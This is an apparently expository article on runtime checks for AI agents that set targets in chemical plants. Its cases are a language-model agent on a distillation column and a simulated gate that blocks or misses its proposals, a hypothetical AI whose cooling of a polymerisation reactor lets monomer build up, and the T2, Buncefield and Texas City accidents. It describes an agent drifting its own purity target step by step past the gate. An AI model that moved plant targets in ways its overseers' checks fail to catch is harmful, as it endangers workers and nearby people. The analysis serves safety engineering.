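### Where the language model helped and where it did harm

In tests without the gate, the language model performed two tasks at 16 combinations of feed flow and composition. In the first, it had to bring the column to its specification from an off-specification start. Its 95th-percentile error was about 36 per cent of the error under predictive control alone. The study attributes the difference to the predictive controller's linear model, which describes the column well only near one operating point, while the language model could choose intermediate targets.

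Two limitations weaken the evidence for this advantage. The study did not compare the agent with a nonlinear predictive controller, the usual remedy for that weakness. About 416 of the agent's 800 runs on this task also failed to finish. If runs with difficult starts failed more often, the results from the completed runs overstate the agent's performance.

In the second task, the column started on specification and only had to stay there when the feed changed. The agent's error was about ten times that of predictive control, with a confidence interval reaching 16 times. The study concludes that language models should not be used for this kind of routine regulation. A smaller test at the normal operating point supports this conclusion. When the agent sent its targets directly to the PID loops, the column performed worse under all four feed disturbances than it did when the same loops had fixed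 targets.

Much of the harm arose because the instructions told the model to minimise the error without making clear that the error meant distance from the original specification. When a larger feed flow made the products less pure, the model sometimes took the impure product as its new target. The controllers then aimed for that target, the purity fell further, and the model lowered the target again. In one case the bottom product was heading for 69 per cent lighter liquid instead of 1 per cent.

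The table gives the error for the two operating points where this happened, after feed flow rose by a further 20 per cent. Over one hour-long run, an error of 0.6 corresponds to an average deviation of about one percentage point, counting both products together.

| Operating point and measure | Ungated | Gated | Ungated, with clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High flow, rich feed: median | 6.40 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
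| High flow, rich feed: 95th percentile | 11.5 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| High flow, lean feed: median | 2.41 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| High flow, lean feed: 95th percentile | 9.48 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

In the worst runs at the first operating point, the gate reduced the average deviation from about 19 percentage points to little more than one, but it did not bring the column back to specification. It accepted the first lowered targets because each one, held for 30 minutes, kept the column within all nine constraints. Only the sequence of targets was dangerous, and the gate never simulated that. By the time it blocked a proposal, the last accepted target had already drifted, and the gate kept the column at that target.

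Adding one sentence of instruction worked better than the gate. It reduced the failure from six of ten runs at the first point and five of ten at the second to none at either. A plant would still want both, because someone could write that sentence only after finding the failure, whereas the gate contained the failure without any knowledge of its cause.

### Why the gate blocked the right setpoints

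The gate checked 1,839 proposals in 200 runs and blocked 590, or 32 per cent. In 534 of these cases, the broken constraint was the 99 per cent upper limit on the purity of the top product. The specification was also 99 per cent, so the limit left no room above the target. After most feed disturbances, the predictive controller settled the purity between 0.004 and 0.063 percentage points too high. The gate then blocked the proposal, even if the proposed value was the specification itself.

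This limit probably has nothing to do with safety. The conference paper *Active Constraint Regions for Economically Optimal Operation of Distillation Columns* treats excess purity as a waste of energy. An excess of 0.063 percentage points wastes very little energy.

The study also counts 318 blocks that corrected "actively harmful proposals", which seems hard to reconcile with 534 blocks caused by a badly placed limit. The two figures overlap, because one classifies the blocks by cause and the other by effect:

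- In 318 blocks, the gate replaced a proposal that departed from the specification.
- In 221, it blocked the specification and replaced it with the specification, so nothing changed.
- In 51, it had no accepted setpoints to fall back on, and the run ended.

The badly placed limit caused 534 blocks, including 50 of the 51 that ended runs. Even if it also caused all 221 blocks that had no effect, it still accounts for at least 534 − 50 − 221 = 263 of the 318 corrections. In those cases the gate removed a poor target, but it would have blocked a good one too.

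The label "harmful" also needs some care, since it covers any proposal away from the specification. With the gate, the median error at the normal operating point fell from 0.198 to 0.061 after a drop in feed flow, and from 0.013 to 0.007 after a change in feed composition, so the evidence points only to small losses of product quality. The results improved in these runs because the gate admitted the specification at the start and blocked every later proposal, which left the language model with no further influence on the column.

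The gate reduced performance most when the feed flow was low and the feed was rich. The ungated agent performed well under these conditions, but all 50 gated runs ended at the first proposal, which was the specification. The simulated purity exceeded the limit by 0.048 percentage points after six seconds, before any disturbance began.

A real plant cannot end the run as a simulation can. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework in which language model agents respond to plant faults, and control passes to a safety fallback if they find no acceptable plan in time. The column would need a similar fallback, such as fixed setpoints under the existing controllers. Even then, an operator who sees the gate reject 11 of 12 proposals in an hour may stop reading its messages and miss an important one.

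### Giving the setpoint some room

The simplest remedy is to set the target slightly inside the limit. Control engineers call the distance between a setpoint and a constraint "back-off" (Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad, 2020). A target of 98.9 per cent would leave 0.1 percentage points of room, more than the largest overshoot in the study. This would probably have prevented most of the 534 blocks, though the study leaves the test to future work.

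The same problem can arise outside this experiment. Jacobsen and Skogestad, in *Active Constraint Regions for Optimal Operation of Distillation Columns*, explain that a plant makes the most of its valuable product by keeping the purity at the minimum allowed. The economic target is therefore at a limit, and a gate that enforces that limit without a tolerance will keep blocking it. An owner has to choose the targets and the gate's limits together. It would also help to separate quality limits, where a small violation could trigger only a warning, from limits that protect people and equipment.

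*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) analyses agents that may propose again after a refusal, incurring a penalty each time. It finds that the supervisor permitting the most at each step can interrupt the agent far more in total than a stricter one. The column's drifting targets suggest how this might happen. The gate admitted the early drift and then blocked 23 of the 120 proposals at the first operating point. A rule against lowering the purity target without an operator's consent could have stopped the drift at its first step.

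### What changes on a real column

The gate's copy of the column was the simulator itself. It started from the column's exact state and used the same equations, so its predictions had almost no model error. The study reports that the gate caught 100 per cent of the violations, but notes that this was guaranteed because the gate's own predictions were used to define a violation.

A real column would not match its model this closely. Skogestad and Morari (1988), in *LV-Control of a high-purity distillation column*, list three sources of mismatch between model and plant: errors in the flows that the controllers command, nonlinear behaviour, and changes in the amount of liquid at the top and bottom. They found that linear controllers could still perform acceptably because they keep correcting themselves with new measurements. A gate can't rely on this correction, because it has to approve or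 reject an action before those measurements exist.

A small flow error can significantly affect purity. At the normal operating point, half of the feed leaves at the top. If the real top flow is 1 per cent higher than the model assumes and the bottom product is unchanged, the top purity is about 98 per cent instead of 99. That difference is 15 times the largest overshoot that triggered the gate, and half the permitted range of 97 to 99 per cent. The controllers would eventually correct the flow, but until then the gate's prediction could be wrong in either direction. An analyser that reads 0.1 percentage points too high would have a similar but smaller effect.

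Tightening the limits to allow for model error would make matters worse on this column. An allowance of half a percentage point would lower the upper limit to 98.5 per cent, so the specification could never pass.

The study argues that the design could transfer to other plants, such as semiconductor, pharmaceutical and water-treatment plants, because it needs only a process model, a list of limits and a way to send setpoints. It presents this as a claim about architecture, not evidence from several plants. Results also varied between language models. When holding the column on specification, Nemotron-3-Super, from a second model family, had 1.7 to 2 times the error of predictive control, compared with ten times for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But Nemotron-3-Super completed only 33 of 800 runs on the task of reaching the specification.

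### Five checks on a larger simulated plant

The closest comparison is *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026). It simulates a reactor joined to a distillation column, including pressure, standby pumps and 11 trips. Language models had to respond to 20 fault scenarios, such as a failed pump or a leaking drum. Without intervention, 18 of them ended in a plant stop.

Vyas and Mercangöz compared five arrangements for checking the models' proposals. The first checked only whether the control system could carry out the command. The second called the same language model again to judge the proposal. The third simulated the proposal for 30 minutes. The fourth applied ADMIT, the framework behind ADMITBench. ADMIT tests whether a proposal has proper evidence, authority and procedure, but does not predict its effect. The fifth added a simulation to ADMIT's tests. The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios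 still ended in a stop under each arrangement.

| Check | GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Language model as judge | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Simulation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| ADMIT | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| ADMIT and simulation | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

In the first column, GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes while a fault lasted. In the others, a model acted once per fault unless a new serious alarm or pump failure occurred. Simulation helped most when the model kept intervening, which is also how the agent on Column A worked. When the models acted less often, the choice of check made little difference except for Llama, the smallest model. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once, so a difference of one or two stops means little. Llama's improvement is larger, but the form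 that ADMIT requires may have helped the model choose a useful action, apart from any effect of blocking.

A simulation's prediction helped the plant withstand a leak from the reflux drum, which holds the condensed liquid. The unchecked agent lowered the drum's level setpoint, so the plant withdrew still more liquid and stopped after about 23 minutes, compared with 46 minutes if no agent had intervened. The simulation led instead to a lower feed rate and a higher temperature target at the top of the column, which kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

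This check was also very strict at first. In the repeated-decision runs, it accepted the first proposal in only 3 per cent of decisions because it required a full return to normal operation. But when no proposal achieved that, it could apply the best one that improved on doing nothing. The gate on Column A did not compare proposals with doing nothing. If it had, there would have been no reason to reject a proposal for a slight excess of purity that would have occurred anyway.

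In four scenarios the condenser lost most of its cooling, and Vyas and Mercangöz found no single permitted action that kept the plant within its limits. They did not rule out a combination of actions, but if a check can only pass or block single actions, the remaining options are to hand control to an operator or shut the plant down.

Here too, the simulated copy matched the plant exactly, and the plant's clock paused while the models and checks ran. A real plant would keep running during that time. In the experiment, the plant stopped within 6.9 minutes after the reflux pump failed. Detecting this fault took two minutes in a separate test, and Qwen3 8B with simulation averaged 5.6 minutes per decision, so its answer would have come too late. GPT-5 nano with simulation averaged about two minutes, which would have left time to start the standby pump.

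Fixed priorities between constraints avoid the simulation time and the need for an accurate plant model. Nogueira and Skogestad's *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory* (2026) assigns each language model one controlled variable. When two requests conflict, fixed selector rules choose between them in the same way whatever the models propose. This works only if engineers have ranked the constraints correctly. Nogueira and Skogestad tested the rules on the simulated ventilation of a dairy barn, where far less can go wrong than on a distillation column.

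## A polymerisation reactor whose main hazard no thermometer shows

On Column A, the gate checked quantities that the simulation supplied exactly. In many chemical reactors, the most important quantity for safety is the amount of unreacted material in the vessel, and few plants can measure it while a batch is running.

A semi-batch reactor is a stirred vessel that operators fill gradually. To make a polymer, they start with water and a little monomer, the small molecules that link into long chains, and feed in the rest over several hours. The reaction gives off heat, and cooling water in a jacket around the vessel carries it away. Once nearly all the monomer has reacted, the operators empty the vessel and start the next batch.

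The gradual feed is a safety measure. If each kilogram of monomer reacts soon after it enters, the vessel never holds much unreacted monomer, and closing the feed valve soon stops the heat. But if monomer enters faster than it reacts, it accumulates. If the cooling then fails, the accumulated monomer keeps reacting and heats the contents, which speeds up the reaction. Temperature and pressure may then rise out of control, which engineers call a runaway. Zhou and Matias (2026), in *A Theory-Guided Advanced Regulatory Control Synthesis for Cooling-Limited Exothermic Semi-Batch Reactors*, link major accidents of this kind to lost cooling and to reactions that nobody had properly studied.

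### Why a cooler reactor can be more dangerous

Engineers describe the hazard by calculating how hot the contents would get if the cooling failed completely and the feed stopped at the same moment:

temperature after cooling failure = present temperature + unreacted fraction × adiabatic temperature rise

The adiabatic temperature rise is the warming that the full charge of monomer would cause if it all reacted and no heat escaped. The unreacted fraction is the share of that charge now waiting in the vessel. (Early in a batch there is less liquid to absorb the heat, so the real figure is somewhat higher than this simple version gives.)

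Suppose the adiabatic rise is 150 °C and the contents begin to decompose at 130 °C, releasing gas and much more heat. The reactor normally runs at 80 °C with 10 per cent of the charge unreacted. If cooling failed, the contents would reach 80 + 0.10 × 150 = 95 °C, still 35 °C below the temperature at which decomposition begins.

Now an AI lowers the temperature setpoint to 65 °C, perhaps to improve the product or because a lower temperature seems safer. The reaction slows while the feed continues, and after some hours half of the charge is in the vessel unreacted. If cooling failed at this point, the contents would heat up to 65 + 0.50 × 150 = 140 °C and decompose. A check with an upper temperature limit passes the new setpoint because 65 °C is further below the limit than 80 °C was.

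| Reactor temperature | Unreacted | Temperature after cooling failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80 °C (normal) | 10% | 95 °C |
| 65 °C (just after cooling) | 10% | 80 °C |
| 65 °C | 28% | 107 °C |
| 65 °C | 50% | 140 °C |
| 80 °C | 40% | 140 °C |

How much monomer accumulates depends on the reaction. By a common rule of thumb, reaction rates double with every 10-degree rise, so cooling by 15 degrees would slow this one by a factor of about 2.8. At the same feed rate, the unreacted share would rise gradually from 10 towards 28 per cent. Reaching 50 per cent would take a more temperature-sensitive reaction or a faster feed, but even at 28 per cent, a cooling failure would leave the cooler reactor 12 degrees hotter than one that had stayed at the original temperature until the failure.

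A lower temperature limit would catch the AI's move, and a plant should have one that closes the feed when the reactor is too cold. It would not catch the case in the last row of the table. Monomer also accumulates at 80 °C if the feed is too fast, the stirrer stops, or someone forgets to add the chemical that starts the reaction.

Reheating the reactor can also be a mistake. With half the charge still unreacted, returning to 80 °C speeds up the reaction in all of it at once, which may release heat faster than the jacket can remove it.

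### Using the predicted temperature as a limit

As monomer reacts, the contents warm, but the remaining monomer can then heat them by that many fewer degrees, so the predicted temperature stays the same. Feeding monomer raises it, and removing heat through the jacket lowers it.

This explains the second row of the table. When the AI cools the reactor, the predicted temperature immediately falls from 95 to 80 °C, so even an effect check would show an improvement if it simulated only a short period. The danger comes later from the feed, which can raise the predicted temperature by up to 30 K an hour if the plant adds a fifth of the charge per hour. A gate that simulates 30 minutes, like the one on Column A, would predict at most 95 °C and pass the new setpoint.

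A check can avoid this problem by evaluating the feed at every step, regardless of its earlier result for the setpoint. Suppose it runs every ten minutes and the owner sets the limit at 120 °C, ten degrees below decomposition. Ten minutes of feed add at most 5 K, so the check allows feeding to continue only while the predicted temperature is 115 °C or lower. It would close the feed valve no sooner than 70 minutes after the AI's move. If the cooling then failed, the contents would peak below 120 °C. The limit already accounts for the worst cooling failure, so the check doesn't have to detect it.

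Lucia, Andersson and colleagues (2014) used a polymerisation reactor with a limit of this kind to compare ways of handling uncertainty in predictive control. A related conference paper, *Efficient Robust Economic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control of an Industrial Batch Reactor*, has a co-author from the chemical company BASF. Other researchers have since used the reactor as a test case, and *Industrial polymerization reactor*, an example supplied with the predictive control toolbox do-mpc, gives the reactor's equations and numerical values.

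In that example, the controller sets the feed rate and the temperature of the water entering the jacket and an external heat exchanger. It has to make 20,680 kg of polymer as fast as possible. For the sake of product quality, it should keep the reactor within 2 degrees of 90 °C. For safety, the predicted temperature after a complete cooling failure must stay below 109 °C:

T_ad = T_R + (ΔH / c_p) × (m_A / m_total)

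Here T_R is the reactor temperature, ΔH is the heat released per kilogram of monomer, c_p is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of the contents by one degree, m_A is the mass of unreacted monomer and m_total is the mass of everything in the vessel. With the example's values, ΔH / c_p is 950 / 5.0 = 190 K. At 90 °C the reactor is 19 degrees below the limit, so monomer may make up at most 10 per cent of the contents by weight. The batch starts at 7.8 per cent, which gives a predicted temperature of about 105 °C.

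No plan may break the 109 °C safety limit, but the controller may exceed the 92 °C quality limit on the reactor temperature, although its calculation penalises this heavily. The gate on Column A does not separate safety limits from quality limits in this way.

The example also allows for errors of up to 30 per cent in the reaction heat and the reaction rate. At each step, the controller's calculations cover nine combinations of high, normal and low values and extend about 17 minutes ahead. If the reaction heat is 30 per cent above normal, ΔH / c_p becomes 247 K and the permitted monomer falls from 10 to 7.7 per cent. The starting mixture would then be slightly over the limit, at 109.4 °C. The controller would not detect this from the starting value it receives, because the code calculates that value with the normal reaction heat.

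Optimisers also tend to run at a limit on reactors like this one. In *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026), the most profitable operation of a similar reactor kept the temperature at its upper limit for most of the batch. In Zhou and Matias's mathematical analysis, the fastest possible batch under their assumptions never spends time cooling a reactor that is below its temperature limit, because a warmer reactor would finish sooner. An AI trained only for speed is therefore unlikely to choose 65 °C and more likely to feed the reactor too fast, which leads to the same hazard at a normal temperature.

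### Letting an AI tune the recipe

Most batch plants follow a recipe, a fixed sequence of steps such as "raise the feed until the vessel holds a given mass, then hold the temperature". *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025) compares two ways of using reinforcement learning on the polymerisation benchmark. In one, the AI set the feed and the two water temperatures directly. In the other, it could only fill in the numbers in a recipe whose pattern experts had designed.

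The recipe has three phases and 14 numbers, including the rate at which the feed increases, the temperature setpoint for each phase, the settings of the main temperature controller, and the mass, time or feed rate at which a phase ends. Before each phase, the AI chooses that phase's numbers based on the current state of the reactor. Ordinary PID controllers then run the phase.

Brandner and Lucia trained the AI with three goals: more product, a shorter batch, or both. Each trained system then ran 50 simulated batches from starting conditions absent from its training.

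| | Direct control | Recipe tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint violations | 1.54% of all observed states, for the best system | none, for all three systems |
| Batch time | longer than with the fixed manual recipe | more than an hour shorter than with the fixed manual recipe |

Direct control was also very hard to train. Of 288 systems, only 58 finished all their batches within five hours each, and only two of those kept constraint violations below 5 per cent of states. A predictive controller with an exact model of the reactor was still the fastest method.

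The result is a good reason to limit what an AI can change, but it doesn't show that recipe tuning is safe. Even with no violations in fifty batches, the true violation rate could be as high as about 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The tests were all simulated, and Brandner and Lucia leave trials on real equipment to future work.

Exceeding the limit on predicted temperature does harm only if the cooling fails while the limit is exceeded. If the cooling failed once in ten years, and the whole 1.54 per cent were violations of this limit, the two would coincide about once in 650 years. To meet Goteti's target of one in 100,000 years, the remaining protections would have to reduce the risk by a further factor of about 150. Violations and cooling failures could coincide less often than this estimate, because the study counts violations of all constraints together, or more often, because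 weak cooling may cause both.

Both versions penalised violations heavily during training, but neither included a runtime check. Brandner and Lucia suggest that a recipe should be safe if its values stay within ranges that experts have certified, which a runtime check could enforce. But a steep feed increase and a low temperature can each be within range and together cause the accumulation in the earlier example.

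An effect check suits recipe tuning well because the AI makes few decisions. The check could spend a minute or more simulating a whole phase before approving it. It should also keep calculating the predicted temperature during the phase and close the feed if necessary, since the AI cannot correct its numbers until the phase is over.

### Estimating what has not reacted

Every calculation so far has used the amount of unreacted monomer as if an instrument measured it. The toolbox example assumes direct measurement of all the model's states. The inputs to Brandner and Lucia's AI likewise included the mass of monomer and the predicted temperature after cooling failure. But plants generally cannot measure composition online, as Zhou and Matias point out, so a real check has to estimate the amount of monomer.

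The usual way to estimate the unreacted monomer in the vessel is a heat balance. The cooling water's flow rate and its inlet and outlet temperatures show how much heat the jacket has removed. Adjusting that figure for any warming of the contents and for the cold feed gives the heat released by the reaction. Dividing this by the heat each kilogram of monomer releases when it reacts gives the amount that has reacted, and subtracting that from the amount fed gives the amount left.

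The amount of unreacted monomer is a small difference between two large amounts, so a modest error in either causes a large error in the result. For example, if the reactor is at 80 °C with 80 per cent of the charge added and 70 per cent reacted, 10 per cent is left. If the monomer releases 10 per cent more heat than engineers assumed, the heat balance wrongly gives 77 per cent reacted and only 3 per cent left. The check then predicts 84.5 °C after a cooling failure, while the correct figure, with the higher reaction heat, is 96.5 °C. A water meter that reads too high also makes the reactor look safer than it is.

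The cautious alternative is to assume that nothing has reacted. At 80 °C, the check would have to stop the feed after a third of the charge, because 0.33 × 150 K uses up the 50 K margin below 130 °C. The plant could never finish a batch that way, so it has to rely on the estimate.

*Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with State Estimation* (2017) notes that predictive controllers commonly treat an estimated state as exact. It proposes a method, tested on a simulated semi-batch reactor, that carries the estimate's uncertainty forward through the prediction and requires the plan to stay within the limits with a chosen probability. To keep the limits from tightening too far, the method stops this uncertainty from growing after a certain number of steps. The method deals mainly with random errors. A wrong value for the heat of reaction shifts the estimate in the same direction throughout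 the batch, and the method helps with that only if someone has included this value among the uncertainties.

Zhou and Matias avoid the estimate by using the cooling demand from the temperature control loop. If the demand exceeds what the cooling system can deliver, their controller reduces the feed, then restores it as capacity becomes available. In simulations with incorrect model parameters and reactions missing from the model, batches took about as long as with a much more complicated predictive controller.

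Raising the feed rate when there is spare cooling capacity is attractive because a plant already has the signal. But that signal shows how much heat the reaction is releasing now, while the hazard is the heat it has yet to release. A reactor that is too cold to react properly needs little cooling, so the rule would add feed when unreacted material is already accumulating. The design relies on a separate loop to hold the temperature at its prescribed value. If an AI can change that value, the plant still needs a limit on the predicted temperature.

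Even a perfect estimate helps only if it comes early enough to act on. Once the reactor is at 65 °C with half the charge unreacted, closing the feed valve leaves the predicted temperature at 140 °C. The predicted temperature falls only as the monomer reacts and the jacket removes the heat, so it won't fall if the cooling has already failed. By then, a trip that closes the feed at high temperature can't remove the monomer already in the reactor. The plant needs emergency cooling, a chemical that stops the reaction, or a relief system large enough for a runaway.

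### The runaway at T2 Laboratories

T2 Laboratories, a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, had none of these when it lost cooling on 19 December 2007. The resulting explosion killed four people, injured 32 and threw debris up to a mile away. No AI was involved. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) reconstructs what happened.

T2 made a petrol additive in a 2,450-gallon reactor (about 9,300 litres). The first step combined molten sodium with an organic compound in a solvent. T2 loaded all the reactants before starting this step so, unlike in a semi-batch plant, there was no feed to stop. Workers heated the mixture until the reaction could sustain itself, switched off the heating at about 149 °C and started the cooling at about 182 °C. City water boiled in the jacket, and the steam carried the heat away.

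That day the temperature kept rising. At 1:23 pm the process operator had a colleague call the owners to report a cooling problem, and at 1:33 pm the reactor burst.

Laboratory tests by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board showed that the standard recipe could produce two reactions. The intended one occurred at about 177 °C. Above 199 °C, the sodium also reacted with the solvent, and the pressure in a sealed test cell then rose by as much as 2,200 bar a minute. At that rate, the pressure in T2's reactor would have climbed from 28 bar, where its relief disk was set to open, to the vessel's rated maximum of 41 bar in less than half a second. The investigators concluded that once the second reaction began, a relief device with that setting would probably have been useless, whatever its size. A disk set at 5 bar would probably have opened during the first reaction and let the boiling liquid carry off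 heat and reactants.

The owners probably didn't know about the second reaction. One of them had run about 110 small batches in the laboratory, but never above 193 °C, just below the temperature at which that reaction starts. The small vessel also hadn't needed cooling, because it lost heat much more easily than a large one. The warning signs were clearer in production, where three of the first ten batches released heat unexpectedly and one of those ran away. T2 adjusted the recipe and later increased the batch size by a third without a documented hazard analysis.

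A runtime check would have needed two numbers, the adiabatic rise and the temperature at which the second reaction starts, and T2 had neither. If T2 had set a limit of, say, 250 °C without knowing them, even an excellent algorithm would have passed the batch. With the right numbers, the check would have blocked heating, since the sealed tests show that the full charge could reach the second reaction without cooling. It would also have blocked every earlier batch made to the same recipe. An owner might well have blamed 174 blocked batches on a fault in the check rather than on the recipe, which was the actual problem.

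A check that monitored only for lost cooling would have had about ten minutes after the telephone call, which is plenty of time for a computer. But the cooling system had no backup the operator could use immediately, and the relief disk was set too high. Detecting the failure sooner would have given people time to get away, but the control system would still have had no way to stop the reaction.

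### What people still have to watch

The most direct way to test an estimate is to take a sample from the vessel and measure the unreacted monomer in a laboratory. If the result takes half an hour and the plant feeds a fifth of the charge per hour, up to another 10 per cent of the charge may have accumulated by then, enough to heat the contents by 15 K if it reacts. Sampling is therefore too slow to protect against a sudden problem, but it can reveal an estimate that has drifted over hours or from batch to batch. Laboratory measurements are often costly, and Himmel and colleagues note that some data from a batch arrive only after it ends. The owner has to decide how often to sample, and more frequent sampling makes sense after a change of supplier or a repair to the water meter.

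Operators can also use the heat balance directly. In the example, normal feeding adds enough monomer each hour to heat the reactor by 30 K, and in steady operation the jacket removes that much heat. If the jacket removes only 20 K an hour while the feed continues and the temperature is steady, the predicted temperature is rising by 10 K an hour, and someone needs to find out why. At the end of the batch, the total heat removed should match the heat expected from the monomer fed. A persistent gap suggests a faulty meter or a wrong value for the reaction heat, which will also make the check wrong in the next batch.

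The two numbers behind the limit are specific to one recipe. A more concentrated feed increases the adiabatic rise, and a different solvent may start to decompose at a lower temperature. If an AI can alter more than the timing and temperature of a recipe, engineers have to repeat the laboratory tests before they approve the change, including at temperatures above those they expect in production.

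Finally, the plant has to maintain its cooling supply. At T2, any one of a stuck water valve, a leaking drain valve, a blocked pipe or a wrong temperature reading could have disabled the cooling. Mineral scale could also have built up in the jacket, since the water boiled there. Employees told investigators that the company ran the cooling equipment until it failed. Inspectors can test the valves and the backup supply between batches, and engineers can track how well the jacket removes heat. They should compare batches at the same stage, because cooling also weakens during each batch. In the polymerisation benchmark, heat transfer from the contents to the wall falls by almost half as the watery starting mixture becomes finished polymer.

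## Buncefield and Texas City, where the instruments were wrong

The 2005 explosions at the Buncefield fuel depot in England and BP's Texas City refinery in the United States did not involve AI, but they are a good test of runtime checks. In each case, people kept pumping liquid into an overfilling vessel while its level gauge gave a false reading. The gauges were wrong even though a liquid level is much easier to measure than unreacted monomer. Both vessels also had alarms and a separate high-level switch, but none of these stopped the filling.

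### A stuck gauge at Buncefield

At 6:50 pm on 10 December 2005, petrol began to flow from a pipeline into Tank 912, which could hold 6,000 m³. At 3:05 am the level on the control-room screen stopped rising, although the tank was still filling. ARIA, a French government database of industrial accidents, gives the stuck reading as two thirds of capacity. That figure is probably rough, because at the recorded 550 m³/h even a tank that started empty would have been about three quarters full by then. At 5:37 am petrol began to spill from vents in the roof, and a vapour cloud spread to about 360 metres across. At 6:01 am someone pressed the fire alarm, which started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days.

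The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, a joint report by HSE and the Environment Agency, explains why nothing stopped the flow. Supervisors relied on three high-level alarms to control filling, but all three used the reading from the stuck gauge. The gauge had already stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again, but did not always log the fault.

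The last protection was an independent switch near the top of the tank, which should have closed the pipeline valves when the tank's floating lid lifted a weight. To test it without filling the tank, a technician raised a lever, which set off the alarm, and then had to return the lever to horizontal and padlock it there. The lever could also move below horizontal, a position meant for switches that detect low levels, but on Tank 912 this disabled the switch. The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was only to prevent tampering, so they left it off. Without it, the lever could stay in the lower position or fall into it after a test.

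### A falling reading at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, BP was restarting a distillation tower after maintenance. The tower was 52 metres tall, but its gauge measured liquid levels only between 1.2 and 2.7 metres above the bottom. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the US Chemical Safety Board's report, reconstructs the true level from control-system records.

The night shift filled the tower until the gauge read 99 per cent. The liquid was by then about 4 metres deep, well above the top of the gauge's range. An alarm connected to the gauge sounded at 72 per cent and stayed on throughout the accident. A second alarm, with its own switch, should have sounded at 78 per cent but didn't, probably because worn and misaligned parts had jammed the switch.

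At 9:51 am the day shift resumed pumping, and the rate soon reached 20,000 barrels a day (132 m³/h). The control-room operator had closed the outlet valve after a misunderstanding about where to send the product.

| Time | Gauge reading | Level according to the gauge | True level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:51 am | 97% | 2.7 m | about 4 m |
| 11:16 am | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 am | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
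| 12:42 pm | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 1:04 pm | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The gauge measured how strongly the liquid pushed up on a submerged body. Once liquid covers that body completely, a further rise in level no longer affects the reading, but a change in density does. The reading fell because the furnace heated the liquid and made it less dense. According to the CSB, the gauge was probably not calibrated for this liquid at its operating temperature. The operator saw nothing odd in the falling reading because the level usually fell during a start-up.

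At 1:14 pm liquid overflowed from the top of the tower into the pipe that ran down to three relief valves 45 metres below. The weight of the liquid in the pipe raised the pressure and opened the valves. In six minutes, about 196,000 litres flowed through them towards a drum with a stack open to the air. The drum and stack together could hold about 86,000 litres. Some of the liquid drained into a sewer, and some shot out of the top of the stack. Vapour from the liquid exploded at 1:20 pm, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

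### Replaying the data

Suppose an AI had set the inflow in both cases and a runtime check had tested that setting every five minutes. The table compares a range check, an effect check that reads the same faulty gauge, and a mass balance, which compares the change in level with the measured flows in and out.

| Check | Buncefield | Texas City |
|---|---|---|
| Range check | passes the inflow throughout | passes the inflow throughout |
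| Effect check on the same gauge | passes the inflow throughout | refuses it at 9:51 am if the limit is the top of the gauge; passes it throughout if the limit is 15 m |
| Mass balance | detects a fault by 3:20 am, if it has flow data | detects a fault by 10:01 am |
| *Actual overflow* | *5:37 am* | *1:14 pm* |

The range check fails because neither inflow was abnormal. The Texas City unit could process more than twice the flow it received that day. At Buncefield the flow rose from 550 to 900 m³/h without the supervisors' knowledge, but only shortly before the explosion, so a limit blocking the increase would not have prevented the overflow.

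An effect check at Buncefield would have started from the stuck reading of about 4,000 m³. It would have predicted a volume of 4,275 m³ after 30 minutes of inflow at 550 m³/h, far below the tank's capacity, and allowed the inflow to continue. Five minutes later, it would have made the same prediction from the same reading. The gauge's error grew by 46 m³ between checks, unlike in the earlier tank example, where the gauge read low by a constant amount.

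At Texas City, the result depends on the maximum level allowed in the tower, which BP had not included in its safe operating limits for the unit. If engineers had set this limit at the top of the gauge, the check would have refused the feed immediately, because the reading was already 97 per cent and five more minutes of filling would add almost 0.8 metres. If they had set it at 15 metres, the check would have allowed the feed all morning, because half an hour of filling from an apparent 2.7 metres would reach only 7.3 metres.

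The lower limit would have been hard to keep in force. Operators routinely filled the tower well above the 50 per cent that the procedure required, because a low level could interrupt the flow to the furnace and shut the furnace down. A check that blocked this would have interfered with most start-ups, and the refinery might well have switched it off for start-up, the operation in which it was needed.

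The tower also had no automatic trip on high level. The gauge never read below 72 per cent after the first alarm, so even a trip connected to this faulty gauge would have prevented the accident if it had closed the feed valve at the alarm setting. But the same habit of overfilling would have pressured the refinery to raise that setting or bypass the trip.

### What a mass balance adds

In the tank example, comparing each prediction with the next reading would have revealed a stuck gauge. A mass balance is the simplest form of that comparison:

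expected change = (inflow − outflow) × time

If the gauge shows a different change, at least one of the instruments is wrong or liquid is going somewhere unexpected. Suppose the check at Buncefield had tolerated a difference of 2 per cent of the tank's capacity, or 120 m³. With 550 m³/h flowing in and nothing flowing out, the difference would have reached that limit 13 minutes after the gauge stuck. The check at 3:20 am would have detected it, more than two hours before petrol spilled.

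But the supervisors had no flow reading for this pipeline, which people elsewhere controlled. They could estimate the flow from how fast the tank filled, but that meant using the gauge they needed to check. The emergency stop on their screen had never been connected, so to stop the flow they would have had to telephone another terminal or use a manual call point on the neighbouring site. Two hours would have been enough for a telephone call, but on a faster process the check would need its own way to close a valve.

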